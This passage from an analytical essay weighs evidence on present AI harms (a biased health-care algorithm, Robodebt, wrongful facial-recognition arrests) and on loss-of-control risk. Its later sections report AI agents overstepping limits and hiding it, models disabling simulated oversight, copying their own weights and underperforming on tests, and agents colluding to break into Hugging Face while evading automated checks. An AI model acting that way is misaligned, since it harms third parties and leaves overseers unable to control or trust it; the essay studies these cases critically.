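The Challenger disaster is good evidence that people who want to go ahead can talk themselves into a very low estimate of the risk. It is a less useful model for AI. Price concedes that the engineers were experts on the part that failed, and that artificial general intelligence isn't launching tomorrow. NASA would also have lost little by waiting for warmer weather, while we could lose a great deal from a long halt to AI development. We also remember Boisjoly because he was right. To judge how much such warnings are worth, we would need to count the ones that weren't followed by disaster too.

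The roles are less clear in AI too. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers gave the warning and other people wanted to go ahead. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman warn about the dangers of advanced AI and also want to build it.

Price answers the objection that the engineers had objective probabilities, while nobody has them for AI, by arguing that the difference is one of degree. Nobody had run large statistical trials on the shuttle either, and people who manage risks often have to work with imprecise, disputed numbers drawn from expert judgement. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the need for such numbers, because it is also a choice.

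Price uses commercial aviation as a standard of safety. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He suggests this figure as a very crude upper limit on the risk we might accept from AI that threatens the species.

AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If the limit applies to each year of AI development, it allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per century. If it applies to each new model, and companies release 100 a year, it allows about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century. If it applies to each conversation with a chatbot, and people hold a billion of those a day, it allows 100 catastrophes a day. Another difference is that aviation can tolerate a few accidents a year, because the other planes land safely and investigators learn from the wreckage.

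The rule also doesn't specify how fast the acceptable probability should fall as the stakes rise. If we accepted a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing seven astronauts and lowered that limit in proportion to the number of deaths, we would accept only about a 1 in 117 trillion chance of killing 8.2 billion people, and no test could show that AI, or much else, met that standard.

### The cost of being wrong

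Price takes part of his argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts in a passage he quotes. Emergency room doctors would rather treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients than send one real patient home, while a criminal court would rather let some guilty people go than convict an innocent one. They set opposite burdens of proof because a false negative is the worse mistake in the hospital and a false positive is the worse mistake in the court.

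Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, argues that scientists should consider the consequences of each kind of mistake when deciding how much evidence to require. Her example is research on the poison dioxin, where toxicologists have to decide how strong a result must be before they conclude that it causes cancer in animals. A stricter standard reduces false alarms but misses some real dangers.

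We can put her point into a formula. If *C* is the harm from acting when there is no danger and *L* is the harm from failing to act when there is, acting is better when the probability of danger is above *C*/(*C* + *L*). If sending a heart attack patient home is 99 times as bad as keeping a healthy person overnight, a hospital should admit anyone with more than a 1% chance of a heart attack. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should be at least 91% sure of guilt.

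The threshold depends on the cost of acting as well as the size of the loss. So the bar for investigating a danger can be very low while the bar for an expensive response is much higher. Here is an example with invented numbers. Value each life at $1 million, so that extinction costs $8,200 trillion, and compare two measures:

- A research programme costs $1 billion and removes a thousandth of the risk. It is worth the money if the chance of extinction is above about 0.012%.
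- A halt to AI development costs $10 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk. It is worth the money only if the chance is above about 1.2%.

Both tournament forecasts justify the research, but only the experts' 3% justifies the halt. Different assumptions about costs or effects could move either threshold a long way. Still, two people can agree that a risk is worth studying and disagree about whether to stop building AI.

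Price concludes that anyone who wants to set aside concerns about existential risk needs an exceedingly strong case. That is right if "setting aside" means refusing to look into them, but his conclusion doesn't demand an equally strong case from someone who opposes a particular ban. Price himself doesn't propose a ban, only a research and policy community that works on both short-term and long-term risks.

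Some critics of Douglas's argument want scientists to estimate probabilities as accurately as they can and let decision-makers weigh the consequences of error. Otherwise, a scientist might report 3% instead of 1% because extinction would be so terrible, and a minister might then multiply that by the world's 8.2 billion people, counting the same deaths twice. It makes more sense for the size of the loss to affect how hard scientists look for evidence and what the minister decides.

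### When nobody knows how bad it could get

The sums above assume one definite loss, the death of everybody. For many dangers, nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, worked out what this does to expected value. His "dismal theorem" says that, on certain assumptions, the expected loss has no upper limit. The argument runs as follows:

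1. **Thin and fat tails.** Suppose the growth of people's consumption over the next two centuries follows a bell curve, with disasters far out on the left. A bell curve has thin tails, meaning that extreme outcomes quickly become so rare that we can ignore them. In a fat tail, they become rare much more slowly.
2. **An unknown spread fattens the tail.** We don't know how wide the curve is and must estimate it from past data, say ten observations. Averaging over all the widths that could have produced those data gives a new curve that looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails. On the original curve, an outcome at least five standard deviations below average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. On the new one, the chance is about 1 in 3,700. More data narrow the gap, but no finite amount closes it.
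3. **Losses hurt more as people get poorer.** Economists often assume that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as consumption falls towards zero. On a typical version of this assumption, it is worth four times as much each time consumption halves.
4. **The harm outruns the probability.** Now go twice as far out into the fat tail, so that consumption halves twice as many times. With ten observations, the probability falls by a factor of about 1,000. The value of an extra dollar is squared, so 1,000 becomes a million, and a trillion at the next doubling. The harm eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the total has no limit.

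(Strictly, what has no limit is the amount people today should give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future.)

In the earlier example of the two urns, not knowing the mix of balls left the chance of red at 1/2, but here not knowing the spread makes extreme outcomes more likely. Weitzman concluded that, other things being equal, the more speculative a tiny chance of disaster is, the stronger the reason not to ignore it. Critics who call AI risk speculative usually infer nearly the opposite.

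He didn't think people should pay an unlimited amount, so he put a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. In one of his examples, civilisation is worth 1,000 times consumption per person, and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. By his formula, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. This answer depends heavily on the value placed on civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure. If we lower the 1,000 to 100, his rough figure for the value of an individual life, the same formula gives about 33%.

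Weitzman saw the danger of taking his result too literally. He asked whether it would "freeze all progress" and admitted he didn't have the full answer. He also named "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so other possible catastrophes. He thought none was nearly as critical as climate change, though he acknowledged that this might be little more than intuition.

### How special the conditions are

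William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations don't meet. According to a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), the harm must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail must be fat enough for the harm to grow faster than its probability falls.

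He thought the first condition was unrealistic. If we could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion, Weitzman's assumption about harm would imply that we should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20, or far smaller. Real societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when removing them would cost too much. If the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling, the infinite result disappears, and a thin-tailed curve can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

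To test the second condition, Nordhaus looked at economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. They were common, with output per person falling by more than half over a decade in 1.1% of cases. But the worst disasters were rare enough to keep the expected loss finite, unless people are much more averse to risk than economists usually find. In his simplified model, with a typical value for how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse, the expected loss is infinite only if risk aversion is at least 4, whereas Weitzman's own example uses 2.

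This is reassuring about disasters like those in the data, most of which struck one country while others could still trade with it or send aid. It provides little evidence about a collapse that strikes every country at once.

Nordhaus also noted that the theorem leaves out policy. If the worst asteroid would kill everyone whatever we did, its size wouldn't affect how much we should spend on asteroid defence. Likewise, a huge expected loss from AI is a reason to spend money only if the money would make the loss less likely.

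In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), a reply to the first version of these objections, Weitzman granted that any cap on the harm or the tail easily removes the infinity. But that leaves a large number whose size depends on exactly where someone puts the cap, often for obscure technical reasons. He compared the problem to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when people were right to worry about nuclear war even though nobody could have calculated its probability and it didn't happen.

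If we count only people now alive and give each life a finite value, the loss from human extinction is capped at 8.2 billion lives. The expected loss is then finite, and the theorem adds little to the multiplication in the table. The theorem matters more to someone who puts no limit on the value of the future. But Weitzman's objection to treating a small, imprecise probability as exactly zero doesn't depend on the expected loss being infinite, and Nordhaus largely shared it. Nordhaus found no case where the theorem clearly applied, but he ended by urging careful attention to extreme events, such as earthquakes, financial meltdowns, asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

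## How well present harms are documented

Critics who would put present harms first often say that those harms are documented, while the dangers of advanced AI are not. But "documented" can mean several things. In the case of the insurer that wrongly refuses a stroke patient home care, someone might try to establish:

1. that the harm happened, from the refusal letter and the patient's medical records;
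2. how common it is, from an audit of a random sample of refusals;
3. that AI caused it, by showing that the claim would have gone through without the system;
4. that the alternative would have been better, by comparing the system's mistakes with those of the clerks who used to do the job.

It is usually far easier to show that a harm happened than to show how common it is or whether people would do better than the AI system. A patient who complains may only need to show that the harm happened. A government deciding how much to spend on the problem also needs to know how common it is, and one that wants to ban the system should know whether clerks would do better.

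### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Few cases have good evidence on all four points. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes one that comes close. Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are scarce, so the hospitals use software to score how much care each patient will need. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors decided whether to enrol others above the 55th percentile. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with the software's inputs and scores, which outsiders rarely get to see.

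At the cut-off score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The software didn't use race. The disparity arose because its makers had built it to predict the cost of a patient's care and treated that cost as a measure of need. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients, so an accurate forecast of their costs made Black patients look healthier than they were.

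The researchers then trained new versions on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black in the version that predicted cost and 26.7% Black in the version that predicted chronic illnesses. This is unusually good evidence of what caused the disparity, and it shows that a better system was available.

The researchers also calculated a larger figure, which is quoted more often: without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those above the automatic cut-off, not 17.7%. To get this figure, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The calculation measures the size of the disparity well, but it is a poor guide to what better software would achieve, because it uses the illnesses patients turned out to have, which nobody can know in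 advance.

Optum, the company behind the software, repeated the analysis and got the same result, according to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019). Working with the researchers, it found changes that reduced the bias by 84%. It still called their conclusion "misleading", because hospitals also rely on doctors' expertise. But the doctors in the study had corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores.

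The day after the study came out, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to prove that the algorithm wasn't biased or stop using it (Becker's Hospital Review, *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*). Later work suggests that such problems can often be fixed. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) used data on 4.4 million people in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, to test changes to a related formula that adjusts payments for how ill patients are. They found that the changes could direct more money to minority groups without making the formula fit the data worse overall.

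The "millions" in *Nature*'s headline reflects how widely hospitals and insurers use such software, which they apply to about 200 million people a year. The study didn't measure how many people became sicker or died because they missed a place on a programme. It also didn't test what doctors would have done without the software. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist, told *Nature* that his own team had compared algorithms with human decisions in health, criminal justice and education, and had found the algorithms biased, but less so than the people. His team hadn't published that work, so it can't settle whether the software is less biased than doctors. But anyone who wants to abolish such software rather than repair it needs to make the same comparison.

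### Robodebt and the meaning of "AI"

The Australian government admitted in court that it had acted without a proper legal basis when it used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The system, used between July 2015 and November 2019, took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

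Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. The system averages the A$26,000 over the whole year, counts A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and calculates that they owe money.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A public inquiry later found that the scheme had caused suicides, as the BBC reported in *Robodebt*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. That would bring repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025).

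Even with records this good, the number of victims depends on the definition. The BBC reported that more than half a million people were affected. The class action covered about 648,000, but roughly 202,000 of them had debts that the government had calculated by a more accurate method, using payslips, bank statements and similar evidence.

People dispute whether the Robodebt scheme was AI. It spread a year's income over 26 fortnights, which takes one division. Anton van den Hengel (2023), who directs the Centre for Augmented Reasoning in Adelaide, said that the scheme involved no AI, "just ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* (Monash Lens) agreed that it wasn't an AI system but called it a cautionary tale for an increasingly automated future. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, still includes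 it. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) points out that even a simple automated system can carry its designers' prejudices, in this case a suspicion that people on benefits were cheats, which is a reason to take an interest in such cases.

Whether Robodebt counts as AI makes no difference to its victims, and little to a law on automated decisions, which ought to cover a bad formula as well as a bad neural network. It does matter when someone compares the record of AI with forecasts about AI. Robodebt is one of the best-documented AI harms if any automated rule counts as AI, but that definition also includes spreadsheets. Limiting the term to systems that learn from data excludes Robodebt, which removes one of the strongest examples from the evidence for present harms.

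### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from data to score childcare benefit claims by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. Whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen affected the score. Officials then examined the claims with high scores, but they could also ruin a family without using such a model.

Over several years, Dutch tax officials wrongly treated parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters. Early estimates put the number of parents at about 26,000, and the compensation scheme has since recognised many more. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a mistake as small as a missing signature, and some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned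 the following month. The Dutch data protection authority also found that the tax authority had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

The harm and its wide extent are not in serious doubt, but AI's share of it is much harder to work out. Officials used the model to help choose which parents to scrutinise, but fraud teams also targeted whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them. Officials, not the model, turned a missing signature into a debt of thousands of euros by applying a strict reading of the law, which the courts accepted until 2019. Without the model, the tax authority would still have wronged many people under the same rules, though perhaps different people, with fewer foreigners among them.

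### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry frame from the shop's security video to an old driving-licence photo of him. The police had then shown his picture, among others, to a security contractor who had watched the video but hadn't seen the theft, and she had picked him out. They held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors dropped the case, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed to stop arresting people based on a facial recognition match alone.

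The harm to Williams is certain, and the software's part in it is fairly clear, because without the match the police would have had no reason to look at him. They could still have checked where he was that day. By early 2025 journalists had found at least eight such arrests in the United States, most of them of Black people. That is a minimum, since police reports don't always mention the software and an innocent person may plead guilty to get a shorter sentence. We also don't know how many searches the police run. If those eight were the only cases, the rate would be one wrongful arrest per 1,250 searches if police had run 10,000 searches, or one per 125,000 if they had run a million.

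It is also unclear whether the police would arrest fewer innocent people without the software. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to most of the American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. But the software introduces another source of error when it searches a very large collection of photos. If it wrongly matches one face in a million, a search of ten million will produce ten false matches on average. These will tend to be people who look like the culprit, so a witness who sees one of their photos may well pick it out. That is a good reason to require independent evidence before an arrest, whatever the true error rate is.

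### Fabricated intimate images and fraud

Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video, has made another kind of harm much easier to inflict. Given a few photos of someone, free or cheap tools can now make realistic sexual images of that person, and the user needs no technical skill. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that harms from AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited. (They left bias and privacy out of that year's report, so this isn't a verdict on cases like the Dutch one.)

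In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. If that rate held in a country with 50 million adults, there would be 1.1 million victims. But the estimate rests on about 350 people who said yes, so a small number of mistaken answers could change it substantially. If 1% of respondents said yes because they ticked the wrong box or misunderstood the question, the true rate would be nearer 1.2%. It could also be higher than 2.2%, because many victims will never find out that the images exist. The 2.2% also includes cases of very different severity, from a picture that one person made and deleted to one that spread through a whole school.

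Other common statistics don't show how many people have been harmed either. Bengio and colleagues report that 15% of UK adults say they have seen pornographic deepfakes, which are fabricated images of real people. This measures viewers, not victims, and thousands of people might see a single victim's images. Bengio and colleagues also cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, but that doesn't give the number of videos, which could be 96 out of 100 or 960,000 out of a million.

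Data on fraud are no better. Criminals have used cloned voices and fake video to impersonate executives and relatives, and have sometimes persuaded staff to transfer millions. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. That result makes such fraud plausible, but it doesn't measure how much money people lose to it, and companies and individuals are often too embarrassed to report it.

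Governments can act against some of these harms without exact figures. "Nudify" apps are made to undress people in photographs, and the vast majority explicitly target women. Banning them would remove almost nothing of value, so a ban is easy to justify even if the true rate is half the survey's estimate. Restricting general image or voice software is harder to justify on the same evidence, because many people use it for harmless things.

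### What incident databases count

Much of the evidence about AI-generated content comes from incident databases. People submit reports, mostly news stories, to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group them into incidents. It held well over a thousand incidents by the end of 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses software to search the news. Bengio and colleagues note that monthly reports of harmful AI-generated content in this monitor have risen significantly since 2021.

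These totals count reported events, which vary enormously in size. The arrest of one man counts as one incident, and so does the biased health-care algorithm, although hospitals used software of that kind on millions of people. The totals therefore don't measure how many people AI has harmed.

The databases also miss harms that nobody notices. A patient whom the health-care algorithm passed over had no way of knowing it. Nature reports that Obermeyer's team found the problem by chance while running routine checks on hospital data. The databases leave out harms that victims hide, too, and many that appear only in local newspapers or have become too common to make the news.

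A rising total is hard to interpret for similar reasons. It could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. If reported incidents double while use of AI triples, reported incidents per use fall by a third. The databases still show that a type of harm occurs, and they give researchers somewhere to start. Measuring how often it occurs requires surveys, audits or access to companies' records.

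### Young workers

Job losses are the present harm whose cause is most disputed. El Louadi's table of risks listed the evidence for them as "documented". Bengio and colleagues were more cautious in February 2026, finding no effect on overall employment and only some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some of the occupations most exposed to AI, such as writing.

Newer evidence points the same way. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that AI had not displaced workers on a wide scale, but that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The 19% is a gap between groups, not a count of lost jobs. If both groups start with 100 workers, the same gap appears whether the exposed group shrinks to 81 while the other stays at 100, or the exposed group stays at 100 while the other grows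 to about 123.

Several other explanations are possible. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A change in American tax law, also from 2022, made employing software developers more expensive in the short run. All three would reduce hiring in programming, which is among the occupations most exposed to AI. They would also hit young people hardest, because a company that stops hiring keeps its experienced staff and turns away new graduates. So we would expect a similar pattern even without AI.

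Comparing workers inside the same company can help separate the explanations. If a young programmer and a young receptionist work for the same firm, their employer faces the same interest rates and the same fall in sales. If employment drops mainly in the more exposed job, a general shock to the firm can't explain it. In an earlier version of their work, from 2025, the same economists adjusted for such shocks and still found a 13% relative decline in employment for young workers in the most exposed occupations. This is a serious but incomplete answer to the argument about interest rates, because a firm that had hired too many programmers would cut programmers and keep its receptionists, with or without AI.

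If the 2025 and 2026 figures measure the same thing, the gap has widened, even though the effects of pandemic hiring should have faded by now. This makes AI more likely to be part of the cause than it was a year ago. Economists have observed the gap, but AI's role in it is still an inference, and the size of that role is unknown. If AI is reducing the number of junior jobs, it may also be creating work elsewhere, which would matter for the economy as a whole but would do little for graduates who can't find a first job.

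## What evidence there is of danger from advanced AI

The evidence of danger from advanced AI is as uneven as the evidence of present harm. Some of it comes from real incidents, some from laboratory experiments and some from argument alone. The case for worrying about loss of control has five steps:

1. Some AI systems pursue goals that differ from the ones people meant to give them.
2. Those systems seek power, meaning access, resources or freedom from interference, because power helps with almost any goal.
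3. They are capable enough to get it.
4. People fail to correct them in time.
5. Humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

The argument for catastrophe holds only if every step is true, so plenty of evidence for one step can't make up for a lack of evidence for another.

Hadshar (2023) examined the first two steps in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies AI's long-term effects. She called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". None of the six AI researchers she interviewed was sceptical of the risk, but most described the evidence for power-seeking by AI as at least somewhat speculative or uncertain.

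The table grades the evidence for two versions of each step, a mild one and the one a catastrophe would need. People have already seen most of the mild versions. "Observed in use" covers ordinary use of AI and company tests that affected real outside systems. "Theoretical" means the case rests on argument or proof. "Absent" means researchers have looked and found nothing.

| Step | Mild version | Evidence | Version needed for catastrophe | Evidence |
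|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals: badly specified | Systems do what the instruction rewards, not what its author wanted | Observed in use | The mismatch does enormous damage | Theoretical |
| Goals: wrongly learned | A game-playing agent heads for the wrong place | Observed in experiments | A capable system pursues a harmful goal in real use | Theoretical |
| Power-seeking | Agents take access nobody gave them, to finish a task | Observed in use | Systems gather lasting power | Observed only in contrived experiments, in crude forms |
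| Capability | Agents work for days and break into a company's systems | Observed in use | Systems survive a determined effort to shut them down | Absent |
| Failure to correct | Agents act without permission for days before people stop them | Observed in use | People can never regain control | Theoretical |
| Catastrophe | None | Absent | Extinction, or permanent loss of humanity's prospects | Theoretical |

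### Goals nobody intended

In specification gaming, a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent earned the most points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race, even though it kept crashing and catching fire. Hadshar cites a list of more than 70 such cases. Most come from simple games, but one of her examples is the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied. It was meant to find the sickest patients, but its makers had it predict costs. This algorithm is one of the best-documented cases of present harm, and it is also evidence for the first step towards loss of control.

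The health-care algorithm is evidence only for the mild version of this danger. It made no plans, and its makers could fix it by changing what it predicted. None of the cases Hadshar found was catastrophic. For a catastrophe, the error in a system's goal would have to be subtle enough that people trusted the system with something important, but serious enough to do enormous damage there.

The problem shows some signs of growing with ability. In one study that Hadshar describes, researchers gave badly specified goals to agents of varying ability. The more capable agents strayed further from what the designers intended, sometimes suddenly. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, training on people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing those people that their answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. The training rewarded approval, and a persuasive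 wrong answer can earn as much of it as a correct one.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good instruction. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. Getting the coin and going to that place earned the same reward, so the training didn't distinguish between the two goals. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

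Hadshar found the evidence for this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, much weaker. Every example came from a demonstration, and none had hurt anybody. Researchers could see what an agent did, but not what goal it had learned, or whether it had one at all. A system that has learned the wrong thing is also often bad at its job, which makes the problem easier to notice. One medical model learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of a malignant tumour, and a model like that fails when tested on more varied pictures. A system that stayed competent while pursuing the wrong goal would be dangerous, but Hadshar knew of none in real use. Bengio and colleagues were still using the coin as their example in 2026, which suggests that the evidence hasn't improved much.

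There is now much better evidence that AI agents knowingly ignore their instructions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a non-profit that tests AI systems, listed 44 cases by June 2026 in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its limits and also acted deceptively, such as by hiding what it had done. In five, the deception could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. The catalogue excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so these agents were mostly doing real work or taking ordinary tests of ability.

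We can't tell from the catalogue how often this happens. METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 instances of successful cheating it had found. Another 21 came from documents that Anthropic publishes alongside its models, and only three from OpenAI. That difference reflects what each company publishes more than whose agents behave worse. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much more serious incidents.

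### Why a system might seek power

Suppose an AI agent comes to a fork. If it goes left, someone switches it off, which leads to one final outcome. If it goes right, it stays on and can reach any of nine other outcomes. A goal can be made up by giving each of the ten outcomes a random value. For 90% of goals made this way, the best outcome is on the right, so the agent does best by staying on, although survival isn't part of any of those goals.

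Hadshar cites mathematical proofs about power-seeking, including some that cover agents that don't always choose the best action. She judged the theoretical case for power-seeking to be relatively strong. But companies don't choose a system's goals at random. They can train it to treat switching off on request as the best outcome, and then it will switch off when asked. The proofs give a reason to expect power-seeking if nothing counteracts it, but they don't show whether training will counteract it.

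By 2023, researchers had rarely observed AI systems seeking power. Some agents had done so in very simple simulated worlds, and some language models had written that they would like more resources, though Hadshar pointed out that the models may only have been imitating their training text. She found no convincing case in the real world, and thought one plausible reason was that the systems of the time weren't capable enough or didn't pursue goals consistently enough.

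That explanation is convenient, because no amount of good behaviour by weak systems can count against the theory. But if the explanation is right, cases should begin to appear as systems improve.

Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. One model copied files to new servers after researchers had told it that the files were its own code and weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Other models did worse than usual on tests of ability after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions.

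These experiments show that models can produce such behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how often models would do so unprompted. A researcher who says "at all costs" and leaves the oversight system within the model's reach has strongly encouraged the behaviour. Models also now regularly recognise that they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. They may behave badly because the test seems to call for it, or behave well because they are being tested.

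METR put little weight on such demonstrations when it assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

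### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents taking power they weren't given came a few weeks later. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a piece of software using one specified weakness, and OpenAI meant each to work alone. But the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be done using the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another.

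Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Some agents assigned work to others, and some passed their notes to a successor before their time ran out. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and got into private records there.

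The agents' reasoning, meaning the text that a model writes as it works through a task, suggests why. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but expected an automated scorer to disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified method. They hoped to find clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's data. OpenAI used no such check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting its answer.

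Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them, a broader interest in shared computing systems or login details in 66, and a wish to help other agents in 21. (An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the sorting.)

The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." One refused to take part. Another kept using stolen login details but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the others whether it could email a real researcher to request data, a second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first complied. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none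 that did.

The agents gained unauthorized access to someone else's real systems because it might help with their goal, which is roughly what the theory of power-seeking predicts. Nobody had designed the test to provoke this, and researchers hadn't built the main model involved to misbehave. Hadshar wrote in 2023 that there were no public examples of AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions, but that is no longer true if "power" is read broadly.

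Several facts limit what can be concluded from this incident. It happened during a hacking test, so the agents had been told to attack something, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off filters against cyber misuse. OpenAI had also trained agents to cooperate in some settings, which may explain why they followed each other's requests so readily. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the investigators found no plan to use Hugging Face for anything beyond the test. They found only rare, weak signs of agents reasoning about how to hide from people, although many agents worked on evading automated checks.

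Several agents risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others, contrary to the usual theory that a system will try to keep running. This is only partly reassuring, because a system protects whatever its goal depends on, and that could be a group of agents rather than itself.

A critic could also blame the whole incident on people, because OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and failed to keep them apart. That is fair, but human error is part of the loss-of-control argument, which starts from the difficulty of specifying goals well. The incident shows that these errors can be ordinary ones.

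The investigation had limits. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which left out how the agents came to behave this way and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, though the investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted. They had only six days on site and about 1,300 very long records to read, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of the same model, and the investigators acknowledge that it could have misled them. The agents' motives are therefore less certain than the attack itself, which Hugging Face reported independently.

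### Whether people could stop it

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet work on their own for long enough to escape control. Agents lost track of long tasks and often couldn't cope with unexpected obstacles. In coding, they could reliably finish some tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The fairly mixed writing group included Hadshar, but also Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

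Part of that judgement was soon out of date. By June, METR was reporting that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In July, hundreds of agents worked together on a project for several days and found ways round a series of obstacles.

But escaping control takes more than persistence. Bengio and colleagues expect a system to need many abilities in combination, such as deceiving and persuading people, avoiding oversight and copying itself. METR found agents much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. It concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a serious effort to shut it down.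 METR expected sturdier versions to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

The end of the July attack fits that assessment. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. In the examples that Wijk and colleagues quote, agents that lost their access waited for it to come back or told the others that it was gone. They put up nothing like a fight. (The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems went on after that date, but the investigation didn't cover it.)

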